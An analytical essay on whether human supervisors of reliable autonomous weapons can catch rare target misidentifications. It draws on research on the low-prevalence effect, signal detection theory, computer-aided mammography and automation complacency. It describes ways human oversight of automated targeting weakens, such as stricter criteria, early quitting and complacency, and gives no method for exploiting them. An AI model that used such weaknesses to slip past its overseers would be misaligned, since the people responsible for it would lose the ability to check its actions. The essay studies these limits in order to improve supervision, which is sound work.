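# Human supervision of reliable autonomous weapons: catching rare misidentifications

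## What a human supervisor of a reliable weapon is asked to catch

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by the person who activated it. It compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of a target and attacks when the two match. The person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (A News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Armed forces have used such weapons for decades in narrow roles, mainly to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a person to deal with. Governments have discussed how to regulate them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and in November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to continue for another two years.

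Many proposals for regulation rely on human supervision, in which a person oversees the weapon and stops it when it is about to attack the wrong thing. Armed forces also have reason to want this, since the wrong thing may be their own side. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that people directly supervised all the autonomous weapons then in service except landmines. The law does not require such supervision everywhere. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US military policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack, although officials and commentators often claim that it does.

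Supervision protects people only if the supervisor notices the weapon's mistakes. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it far more often when it is rare than when it is common, which is called the low-prevalence effect. A reliable weapon makes few mistakes, so its supervisor is looking for something rare.

### Two forms of supervision

In one form of supervision, a person approves or rejects the targets a weapon identifies. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a robotic sentry gun detects and tracks a target on its own, then passes control to a command centre, where someone decides whether to fire. An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar arrangement in CODE, a project for groups of unmanned aircraft under one person's control. The aircraft search an area, and when they detect an apparent enemy target, they send their classification to the operator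 for confirmation.

In the other form, the weapon acts unless a person intervenes. Active protection systems, which defend vehicles against anti-tank rockets, fire without approval, but the operator can switch them off if the surroundings make their use too dangerous. Most loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, let the user watch through onboard sensors and intervene. The US Department of Defense calls such weapons "operator-supervised". Its definition, which DefenseScoop quoted in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons that need no further input once active but whose operation a person can override. People disagree about how much power to intervene a supervisor should have. A survey of the debate by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, which JURIST cited in *Autonomous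 Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), found proposals ranging from a right to cancel or suspend an attack, given "sufficient time", to direct control "at all times".

A weapon that needs a supervisor's approval does not fire if the supervisor does nothing, whereas one that a supervisor only watches fires unless the supervisor stops it. Requiring approval is therefore much safer if the supervisor has fallen asleep. It does not offer that protection if the supervisor is awake but fails to recognise a misidentification, because the supervisor will approve the shot.

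Some weapons can also stop themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within its set limits of time, area and other constraints. This helps when the weapon's own data show a problem. But if it classifies a tractor as a missile launcher with high confidence, inside the permitted area and time, nothing in its data will trigger a stop. Only a person who recognizes the tractor can then prevent the attack.

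### The supervisor searches for the machine's mistakes

The word "target" is confusing here because soldiers use it for the thing they attack, while psychologists use it for the thing a person is looking for. The weapon looks for the enemy, while its supervisor looks for misidentifications, cases in which the weapon wrongly classes a person or object as a lawful target. In psychology, prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the searcher is looking for. For the supervisor, it is the share of engagements in which the weapon has misidentified its target.

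According to Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a targeting system can fail to recognise a real threat or identify a threat where none exists, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Only the second kind reaches the supervisor, because when the weapon ignores an enemy vehicle, there is no engagement to approve or veto. Even a correctly identified target may be wrong to attack, for instance because the strike would do disproportionate harm to civilians nearby. The law requires someone to judge that as well, but it is a different judgement from checking what the object is.

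A hypothetical weapon carries out 10,000 engagements and misidentifies its target in 10 of them, a prevalence of 0.1%. Most people would call such a weapon very reliable.

Suppose the supervisor handles 50 engagements a day. With an older model that errs once in 100 engagements, the supervisor sees a misidentification about every two days. With the weapon in the example, the supervisor sees one every 20 working days. If engineers improve that weapon tenfold, the interval grows to 200 working days, or roughly a year. Each improvement spares people whom the older model would have attacked, but it also means the supervisor has to catch the remaining errors after having seen hardly any.

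### What happens when targets are rare

The standard demonstration of the low-prevalence effect comes from visual search, the study of how people find an object among others. Laboratory experiments in this field usually put the object in half of the displays. Targets are much rarer for working screeners. In routine mammography, for example, about 0.3% of women have a cancer to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether this difference matters, using an artificial baggage-screening task. Each display showed overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs of objects against visual noise, a little like an X-ray of a suitcase. The objects stayed visible while the observer searched, and the observer had to say whether one of them was a tool.

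Twelve observers each searched 200 displays with a tool in 50% of them, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 2,000 with a tool in 1%. The last series had to be long because even 2,000 displays contained only 20 tools. The observers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence.

Twenty tools are too few to judge any single observer reliably, since one miss changes the rate by five percentage points. But the group was shown 240 in total, and the result has held up. Summarising later work, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe write that people can miss 30–40% of targets that appear in 1–2% of displays.

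The observers of 2005 were not professional screeners, but Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a test of radiologists. He and his colleagues asked them to read 100 breast-screening cases, half of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also added the same cases to a hospital's ordinary workflow, spread over many months so that cancer stayed about as rare as it normally is. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the ordinary workflow, more than twice the rate in the batch that was half cancers. The cancers were fairly subtle, so the 30% is a poor guide to miss rates in other tasks. The difference between the two rates is more informative because the cases were identical, although a busy clinic differs from an experiment in more than the prevalence of cancer. Wolfe reports similar effects in laboratory staff who read cervical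 smears and in newly trained airport screeners.

A prevalence of 0.1% is lower than any of these. The nearest figures come from a baggage-screening game. Mitroff and Biggs analysed records of millions of searches from the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each turned up less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 30 kinds in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that turned up more than 1% of the time.

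The 27% is not a forecast for the supervisor in the example, because the players had regular practice at finding illegal items. Each kind of item was extremely rare in the game, but the players were looking for all 78 kinds at once, and an illegal item of some kind came up much more often than 0.15% of the time. The supervisor has only ten misidentifications, of all kinds together, in 10,000 engagements. Those ten may also differ in kind, such as a school bus taken for a troop carrier and a man with a spade taken for a man with a rifle, which would make each kind rarer still.

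### Four possible outcomes

Every engagement a supervisor reviews ends in one of four ways. The names below are adapted from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people decide whether something is there when the evidence is uncertain. "Stops" covers both refusing approval and vetoing an attack already under way.

| | Supervisor stops the engagement | Supervisor lets it go ahead |
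|---|---|---|
| **Weapon is wrong** (10 cases) | Catch | Miss |
| **Weapon is right** (9,990 cases) | Wrong veto | Correct approval |

The catch rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of misidentifications that the supervisor stops. The rest are misses. A wrong veto, known in psychology as a false alarm, stops an engagement in which the machine was right. The catch rate and the rate of wrong vetoes both matter. The overall share of correct decisions is close to useless as a measure, because a supervisor who approves everything without looking catches no misidentifications but still decides correctly in 9,990 cases out of 10,000, or 99.9%.

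A supervisor's rates of catches and wrong vetoes depend on two separate things, sensitivity and the decision criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a person can tell misidentifications from correct identifications, regardless of how readily they object. Someone who objects to wrong identifications no more often than to right ones has a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity depends on the person's skill and on what the screen shows, so a blurred thermal image lowers it for anybody. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate instead.) The decision criterion is how much evidence a person requires before saying that the machine has made an error. A supervisor with a strict criterion objects only to glaring mistakes, and so has few wrong vetoes but many misses. If the same supervisor relaxes the criterion, catches and wrong vetoes both increase, while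 sensitivity stays the same.

The distinction matters because rarity appears to act largely on the criterion. In the 2005 experiment, false alarms fell as misses rose, and *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes this joint fall in hits and false alarms as typical. People who search for rare things become more reluctant to say they have found one. Wolfe considers this an important part of the effect but "not the whole story". Searchers also miss targets because they give up too early.

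If a supervisor misses a misidentification, the weapon can attack civilians or friendly troops. A wrong veto may only let an enemy vehicle drive away, but on a ship under missile attack it may lead to the loss of the ship, so supervisors cannot veto at every slight doubt. The Modern War Institute argues that the balance between missed threats and unintended harm must be decided in advance, with regard to doctrine and the rules of engagement, because individual operators cannot settle it consistently in the field. But if the rarity of misidentifications makes supervisors demand more evidence before they object, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, the balance shifts towards missed misidentifications without anyone having decided that it should.

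### Rarity, time on watch and trust

Human supervisors have two other weaknesses that are easy to confuse with the low-prevalence effect, and a supervisor may well suffer from all three at once.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person spends longer on watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, first measured it in the 1940s. Even a rested supervisor can show the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe notes that vigilance experiments use brief signals, which are gone if the watcher fails to notice them, whereas screeners examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on. The two effects are not fully separate, since vigilance researchers have also found that people detect rarer signals less often. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because shorter shifts may help with the decrement but leave misidentifications as rare as before.

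The two forms of supervision roughly match these two lines of research. A person who approves engagements one by one, with the image on the screen until they decide, is much like a baggage screener. A person who watches a weapon act and has a few seconds to stop it is more like the watcher in a vigilance experiment. A US commander responsible for Patriot air-defence missiles described this second job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", as Boulanin and colleagues recount. Patriot crews shot at friendly aircraft in two incidents in Iraq in 2003.

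A complacent supervisor checks a machine too seldom because it has nearly always been right. Boulanin and colleagues write that the more reliable people believe a system to be, the more of their attention goes elsewhere, especially when they have several tasks or machines to look after. Such a supervisor approves the attack on the tractor without examining the picture. The low-prevalence effect can lead a supervisor to approve it even after examining the picture. The 2005 experiment helps to distinguish this effect from complacency, because its observers missed 30% of the rare tools even though they had no machine to trust and no second task to distract them.

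Outside the laboratory, the effects of rarity and trust are much harder to separate. When a weapon's error rate drops, misidentifications become rarer and the supervisor has better reason to trust the weapon, so it is seldom possible to tell from a record of missed errors whether rarity or trust caused them. The supervisor's task also differs from searching for a tool in a cluttered picture, because the weapon has already identified the target and the supervisor has to check that identification for errors. Can a supervisor catch errors that occur once in 1,000 engagements, and if they miss too many, what would help?

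## Why people miss rare targets

A supervisor who approves an attack on a tractor may have made one of several errors. They may have examined the tractor and had doubts, but judged them too weak to justify an objection. They may have stopped looking before they reached the detail that identified it as a tractor. Or they may have recognised it but pressed "approve" out of habit, after doing so hundreds of times that month. These errors need different remedies. For example, letting supervisors take back their last answer helps if they pressed "approve" out of habit, but not if they never noticed the mistake.

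### Two thresholds

Psychologists usually explain strict judgement and early stopping with the dual-threshold model, which Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. The model describes search as a loop:

1. The searcher picks out one item in the picture, usually one that looks likely to be the target.
2. They judge that item. If the evidence that it is a target exceeds their decision criterion, they answer "present" and the search ends.
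3. If it does not, they move on, and the case for giving up grows a little stronger.
4. Once the case for giving up reaches the quitting threshold, they answer "absent". Until then they return to step 1.

When targets are rare, people raise their decision criterion, so an item has to look more like a target before they will call it one. They also lower their quitting threshold, so they inspect fewer items before giving up. A person must inspect a target and then recognise it, so the catch rate is the share of targets inspected multiplied by the share of those recognised. If a searcher inspects 90% of targets and recognises 90% of those, the catch rate is 81%. If both figures fall to 70%, the catch rate drops to 49%.

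A supervisor's loop differs a little because the weapon has already marked the object. The supervisor still has to inspect the details, such as whether the supposed troop carrier has a row of windows, whether the supposed launcher is towing a plough, and who is standing beside it. A supervisor with a low quitting threshold approves after seeing a vehicle of about the right shape. One with a strict criterion sees the windows but still approves, reasoning that some troop carriers probably have them.

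Wolfe and Van Wert found evidence against the idea that people miss rare targets because they grow careless and rush the answer that is nearly always right. They put a target in 98% of simulated bags, which made "present" the usual answer. People gave that answer no faster, but they raised more false alarms and took far longer to give the rare "absent" answer. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The observers' criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" followed the wave, but their sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a single overall criterion could not explain this pattern, and that something separate must govern when people stop searching.

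Eye-tracking shows the quitting threshold more directly. In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) recorded where 39 students looked as they searched displays of 24 items for a letter T among Ls. The study included searches with no time limit, and the students learned after every answer whether it was right.

| Prevalence | Items inspected, out of 24 | Targets missed | False alarms | Time to a correct "absent" |
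|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.9 | 18% | 28% | 8.7 seconds |
| 50% | 9.6 | 33% | 10% | 7.0 seconds |
| 10% | 7.3 | 56% | 1.4% | 5.4 seconds |

At 10% prevalence, the students looked at less than a third of the items. They still found 44% of the targets, so they must have favoured likely items or noticed some targets without looking straight at them.

Peltier and Becker's results also contradict the model's assumption that a search that ends without a find always produces the answer "absent". They made two-thirds of their displays vanish after five or ten fixations (pauses of the student's eyes), and then asked for an answer. When a display without a T vanished after five fixations, students answered "present" 68% of the time at 90% prevalence, and 6% of the time at 10% prevalence. After ten fixations, the figures were 61% and 3%. The students were guessing sensibly, using both the prevalence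 and how much of the display they had already ruled out.

Peltier and Becker acknowledge that cutting a search short may force people to guess when they otherwise would not. But a weapon that fires unless someone stops it can cut a supervisor's search short in the same way. If 0.1% of the weapon's identifications are wrong, a supervisor who has to guess will guess that the weapon is right, and will be correct 999 times in 1,000.

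How long people search also depends on how quickly they have found earlier targets. In the experiments reported in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers added targets to displays at chosen moments partway through a search. When targets appeared after two seconds, people answered "absent" about 25% faster than in a control experiment without the manipulation. They also inspected fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. A supervisor who has seen only obvious misidentifications may likewise learn to look only briefly.

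### A slip of the hand

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that many searchers see the rare target but answer "absent" before they can stop themselves. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays. The observers read on the screen whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, but they weren't told whether their answers were right. Ten of the 20 could reverse their previous answer by pressing an extra key while the next display was showing.

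The ten observers without the correction key missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. The ten with the key missed similar shares with their first answers: 8%, 19% and 27%. Their corrections reduced these to 4%, 10% and 10%, so at 2% prevalence they recovered nearly two-thirds of their misses. Random key presses could hardly explain this, since 94% of all corrections reversed a miss. Even the observers without the key slowed down by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare tool, which suggests that they sometimes knew they had missed it.

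*Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) describes three experiments in which observers searched realistic X-ray images of luggage and could correct their answers. They still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff, whose observers could also correct their answers but had an easier task, had therefore gone too far in concluding that rarity might not be a general cause of high miss rates.

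The difficulty of the search seems to explain the disagreement. In *Why do we miss rare targets?*, Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008) found the effect in both easy and hard searches, but with different causes. When the target stood out at a glance, the misses looked like wrong key presses, and making people wait before answering removed the effect. In searches where people had to check the items one by one, they gave up too early, and the wait did not help.

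Other attempts to slow people down have had disappointing results. When Wolfe and colleagues gave observers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that the observers might have waited before starting to search, or that monitoring their own speed might have distracted them. Both are possible, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced slower responses among several measures that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Wolfe and Van Wert's results at 98% prevalence are also hard to explain by speed alone.

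Slips of the hand are most likely when people answer quickly and repetitively. Fleck and Mitroff's observers took under three seconds per display. They point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, so a reflexive "absent" is unlikely to explain a missed tumour. They also cited a large study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. But in a later hospital test that Wolfe described, radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers in their ordinary workflow, which suggests that slower work does not remove the prevalence effect.

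A supervisor who approves 50 engagements a day works at roughly a radiologist's pace, so strict judgement and early quitting probably matter more than slips. But a supervisor's slips are harder to undo, because they cannot call back a shell, while an airport officer who clears a bag by mistake can still run after the passenger.

### How far rarity shifts the criterion

Researchers separate sensitivity from the decision criterion, written c, with two formulas. H stands for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

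d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the person leans towards "absent", and a higher c means a stricter criterion.

In Fleck and Mitroff's group that could not correct its answers, hits fell from 90% to 69% as prevalence dropped from 50% to 2%, while false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. Putting these group averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 3.7 at both levels, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. By this measure, the observers could tell tools from other objects equally well at both levels but were less willing to report a tool when tools were rare.

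The calculation cannot show why people became less willing to report a target. Pressing "absent" from habit lowers hits and false alarms together, just as a strict criterion does. Giving up early can do the same, because a person who inspects fewer items has fewer chances to find the target or mistake something else for it. A published "criterion shift" may therefore reflect a mix of all three causes, and separating them requires response times, eye-tracking or a correction key.

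*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set performance at low prevalence (1–30%) against performance at medium prevalence (40–60%). The meta-analysis reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It subtracts medium from low, so a negative g for the criterion means that people became stricter when targets were rare.

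The average effect on the criterion was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), and psychologists commonly call an effect of 0.8 large. The average effect on sensitivity was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so the pooled studies give no good evidence that rarity makes people worse at telling targets from other things. The studies varied a good deal. Caruso and colleagues estimate that the criterion effect in a new study would fall between −3.50 and −0.10, so almost any new study should find a shift in the same direction, but some might find a very small one.

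The size of the shift did not differ reliably between professional searchers (radiologists and airport security officers) and novices. Nor did it depend reliably on whether people searched medical images, simulated baggage or everyday objects, or on whether they had a time limit. These null results are somewhat uncertain because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Tasks with tight deadlines also often had fewer items and clearer targets, which could have hidden an effect of time pressure. Still, the results don't support the expectation that trained supervisors would be immune to the shift.

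The true shift may well be smaller than the average of −1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies explain the pattern better. In either case, the direction of the effect seems reliable, because it would take a great many unpublished null results to cancel an effect this large. I would not rely on its exact size when designing a weapon's control room.

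### Below 1%

Most low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had a target prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The supervisor in the example faces a prevalence of 0.1%, so any estimate for that supervisor has to extrapolate beyond the experiments.

One way to do that is to extend the trend that Caruso and colleagues found. The criterion shifted by about 0.054 more for each additional percentage point between two prevalence levels. Going from 2% down to 0.1% covers only 1.9 percentage points, so the trend predicts an extra shift of about 0.1, which is small compared with an average of 1.8. By this estimate, a supervisor of a very reliable weapon would do only slightly worse than an observer in a typical laboratory study.

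Mitroff and Biggs's game records suggest that detection falls much more steeply than the straight line in the meta-analysis. The game, an app called Airport Scanner, shows players simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. The forbidden items range from scissors and water bottles to guns and dynamite, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Detection dropped from 92% for items that appeared about 1% of the time to 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A straight-line relationship could hardly produce such a large drop from such a small change in frequency.

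The two results may measure different things. The players saw some kind of forbidden item often enough that they had little reason to stop searching early. But they had little experience of each ultra-rare item, and may hardly have known what some of them looked like. The more common items may also include some that appeared at rates far above 1%, and some items are surely easier to see than others. A weapon's misidentifications are likely to be rare both overall and for each kind, so it would be unwise to assume that the straight line holds at 0.1%.

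### When nobody points out the mistakes

In many experiments, observers learn after each answer whether they were right. Weapon supervisors seldom get such feedback. If they approve an attack on the wrong vehicle, investigators may establish the error weeks later, or nobody may ever find out. This difference could matter a great deal, because people without feedback sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way.

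In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues had people judge items one at a time, such as coloured dots, faces that might be threatening and scientific studies that might be unethical. As members of a category became rarer, people widened the category to include borderline cases they would previously have left out. A supervisor who behaved like this would object to more borderline identifications as the weapon improved and misidentifications became rarer.

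Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed that in similar tasks, people became stricter about what belonged in a category as it grew rare if they received feedback, and more lenient if they received none. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because a long run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches people that targets are scarce, whereas people who keep answering "absent" without feedback may start to wonder whether they have the right idea of the target.

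The meta-analysis is consistent with part of this account. Feedback after every trial was associated with a shift towards strictness that was 0.97 larger on the same scale, although the size of this difference is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six of those estimates came from a single publication.

Several studies of more practical tasks also found that the low-prevalence effect depends on feedback. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) asked people whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. When mismatches were rare, people missed more of them only if they received feedback. This task is close to a supervisor's, since both involve checking a claimed identity against a picture. Song and Wolfe (2024) found the same dependence when people looked for hazards in road scenes, and Lyu, Trueblood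 and Wolfe (2025) found it when novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Without feedback, people in these two studies did not become stricter about what they counted as a target, but they did not reliably widen the category either. Wolfe (2022) found only weak widening in judgements of skin lesions.

Other results suggest that misses rise even without prompt feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their observers' misses still rose from 10% to 31% when targets were rare. Radiologists seldom learn promptly that they have missed a cancer, yet those in the hospital test missed a far larger share of cancers when cancers were rare.

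Beliefs about prevalence may reconcile much of the conflict between these findings. Fleck and Mitroff's observers had no feedback, but they learned from a notice when tools would be rare. Radiologists know from their training that few women who attend screening have cancer. Papesh and colleagues thought that feedback had worked in their experiment by revealing how rare mismatches were. If so, feedback is one of several ways to learn that targets are rare, and people who already know this can become reluctant to report them even without feedback.

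Supervisors will usually know that errors are rare. An armed force that buys a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is likely to tell its operators, if only to persuade them to trust it. The feedback they get may also be lopsided. A supervisor who wrongly stops a shot at an incoming missile finds out within seconds, while one who wrongly approves a strike on a distant vehicle may see only an explosion. Supervisors who heard complaints about wrong vetoes but nothing about misses would have a further reason to raise their criterion for vetoing.

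It is therefore safer to expect the low-prevalence effect, though perhaps in a milder form than in experiments that give feedback after every trial. The face-matching result is the best reason to doubt this, and it applies mainly to supervisors who judge a single marked object and have little idea how often the weapon errs. An experiment could settle this by giving supervisors the same engagements with and without feedback, and by telling only some of them the weapon's error rate.

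In the example, a supervisor who vetoed more readily, stopping just one more in every hundred correct engagements, would add about 100 wrong vetoes and catch at most ten more misidentifications. Commanders would soon notice the lost shots and complain, so the supervisor would get feedback after all.

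## Whether the effect carries over to people monitoring machines and weapons

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people searched a still picture for something. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon instead has to decide whether to believe a machine's identification, such as "missile launcher". The object may be moving, and the supervisor may have only seconds to decide. Each of these differences could raise or lower the share of misidentifications that supervisors miss.

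### Checking a machine's verdict

The weapon has already marked the object, so the supervisor does not have to search for it the way a baggage screener searches for a knife. This should reduce misses, since many misses in ordinary search happen because people stop looking too early. Marking helps less when the detail that would reveal what the object is lies outside it, such as freshly ploughed rows behind a tractor.

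But a reliable weapon's verdict is also strong evidence. Suppose a supervisor notices something odd in the picture that appears in half of all misidentifications but only 1% of correct identifications. In the example of 10,000 engagements, it would appear in 5 of the 10 misidentifications and about 100 correct identifications, so the odds would still be 20 to 1 that the weapon is right. With an older weapon that is wrong once in 100 engagements, the same oddity would appear in 50 misidentifications and 99 correct identifications, so the odds would be only 2 to 1. A supervisor who reasons well may therefore let a larger share of misidentifications pass as the weapon improves, unless a wrong attack would be so harmful that a 1-in-21 chance of error is enough reason to stop it.

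The weapon misidentifies objects that resemble its targets, at least to its sensors, rather than a random sample of objects. A supervisor who sees only the same blurred thermal image may be misled in the same way. If they also have a colour camera, or a map showing that the object is on a farm, the error may be obvious.

Mammography offers a partial test, because some clinics use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports five experiments in which people searched real mammogram images. Radiologists are hard to recruit for long experiments, so Kunar and colleagues trained other people for the task. Without help, participants looking for one particular kind of cancer missed more cancers when cancers were rare. In the next experiment, prompts imitated the software.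 Participants missed fewer cancers when a prompt marked the right place, but they missed a large proportion when the prompts were wrong.

The last three experiments used a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign, which is closer to a radiologist's job. Correct prompts again reduced misses, while incorrect ones increased both misses and false alarms. The false alarms are more relevant to weapons. If people called healthy tissue a mass because a prompt had marked it, they were accepting a machine's wrong identification, like a supervisor who approves an attack on a tractor that the weapon has misidentified. A cancer that the software failed to mark is more like an enemy vehicle that the weapon did not identify, which the supervisor would never be asked to review.

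In these experiments, Kunar and colleagues found no low-prevalence effect when people had prompts and searched for a range of masses. This counts against a simple transfer to weapons, because prompts may weaken the effect. But people still did badly when the prompts were wrong, which is the situation that matters for a supervisor. The result is also hard to apply because the rare thing in these experiments was the mass, not the software's mistake. People who have grown reluctant to report a cancer will tend to reject the software's marks. The same reluctance to report an error would tend to make a supervisor accept the weapon's identifications.

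Clinical studies have not settled how much radiologists rely on such software. Zheng and colleagues (2004), as described by Kunar and colleagues, found signs that radiologists detect fewer cancers in areas the software leaves unmarked, but only a few radiologists took part and cancers were common in the test. In the randomised trial CADET II, one reader with the software found cancers at about the same rate as two readers without it. Software that is mostly right can thus keep overall detection high even if people handle its mistakes badly. The same could be true of a weapon and its supervisor, so a good combined record would be weak evidence that the supervisor catches errors.

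In another clinical study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found that varying the prevalence of several abnormalities, including rib fractures and nodules, hardly affected professional readers' performance, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. This area summarises how well a reader separates abnormal images from normal ones across all possible decision criteria, so it stays the same if only the reader's criterion changes. Readers could therefore have become more reluctant to report abnormalities when they were rare, and missed more of them, without any change in this measure.

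### Moving objects and short deadlines

Motion can help a supervisor identify an object. A supervisor can recognize a tractor by the way it drives up and down a field, and a vehicle that turns shows more than one side. But motion can also hide a detail before the supervisor has checked it, and a camera on a fast aircraft may show the object only briefly.

In *Visual Search in a Multi-Element Asynchronous Dynamic World* (2011), Kunar and Watson had people search crowded displays for a target without knowing exactly what it would look like. The items could move, stay still or change in brightness. People missed a high percentage of targets, but made fewer errors when they knew the target's exact appearance. They also searched less efficiently for moving items than for still ones, though this disadvantage disappeared when the display held fewer items. A supervisor seldom knows what a misidentification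 will look like, which should make misses more likely, but usually has one marked object to judge instead of a crowd.

Unlike the studies of those displays, *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2023) tested rarity. People watched short dashcam videos and reported whether they saw a hazard. They missed hazards more often when hazards were rare, so the low-prevalence effect also occurs with moving images. Road hazards are a fairly good stand-in for misidentifications because they come in too many forms to memorise. In later work on road scenes, Song and Wolfe found that the effect depended on feedback, which suggests a limit.

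Short deadlines should increase misses because they cut inspection short. But Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of time limits on the criterion shift, so a deadline might add misses at every error rate without widening the gap in miss rates between common and rare errors. A person who must approve each shot can refuse one they have not had time to check, although the weapon's record of reliability gives them little reason to.

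### Watching for failures in reliable automation

Psychologists who study cockpits have run experiments in which people must catch a machine's own failures. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation. The participants steered with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to notice and correct each one it missed. They knew the computer was not completely reliable, but the experimenters had told them to focus on steering and fuel.

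For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25%, which left them two or seven malfunctions to catch every ten minutes. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed 12 ten-minute blocks over four sessions. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block, people with constant reliability caught significantly fewer of these malfunctions. Those with alternating reliability caught more than 80% after four blocks. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey give averages of 82% for alternating reliability and 33% for constant reliability.

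In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped correcting malfunctions. People who were used to constant automation then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group, so even an obvious breakdown evidently did not fully restore their monitoring.

The experiment is better evidence about steadiness than about rarity. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had two failures to catch in ten minutes and people who had seven. If rarity caused the misses, those with two should have done worse. However, the subgroups were small, and neither failure rate was low. Even the better computer overlooked 12.5% of the malfunctions, 125 times the error rate of the weapon in the example. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%.

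*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all, the first of which appears to be the 1992 experiment. The difference in failure detection between constant and variable reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. But when people only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. Constant reliability seems to have impaired detection by letting people shift their attention to other tasks. A supervisor with one weapon and no other duties may therefore do considerably better than one who is also talking on the radio and watching a second weapon.

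Two failures in ten minutes is still a high rate, so Molloy and Parasuraman tested a single failure in a half-hour session in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). One group did all three simulator tasks, another only watched the gauges, and a third did a simple vigilance task. The people with three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's one failure than at noticing malfunctions without automation. In this group and the vigilance group, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The people who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late.

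Time on watch does not always reduce detection. In a study of more than a million women (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016, cited by Kunar and colleagues), radiologists' detection of cancer did not fall as they spent longer on the task. Mammograms stay on the screen until the radiologist decides, while the simulator's malfunctions vanished after ten seconds. Molloy and Parasuraman's results therefore apply more directly to a supervisor who watches a weapon fire on its own than to one who approves engagements at their own pace.

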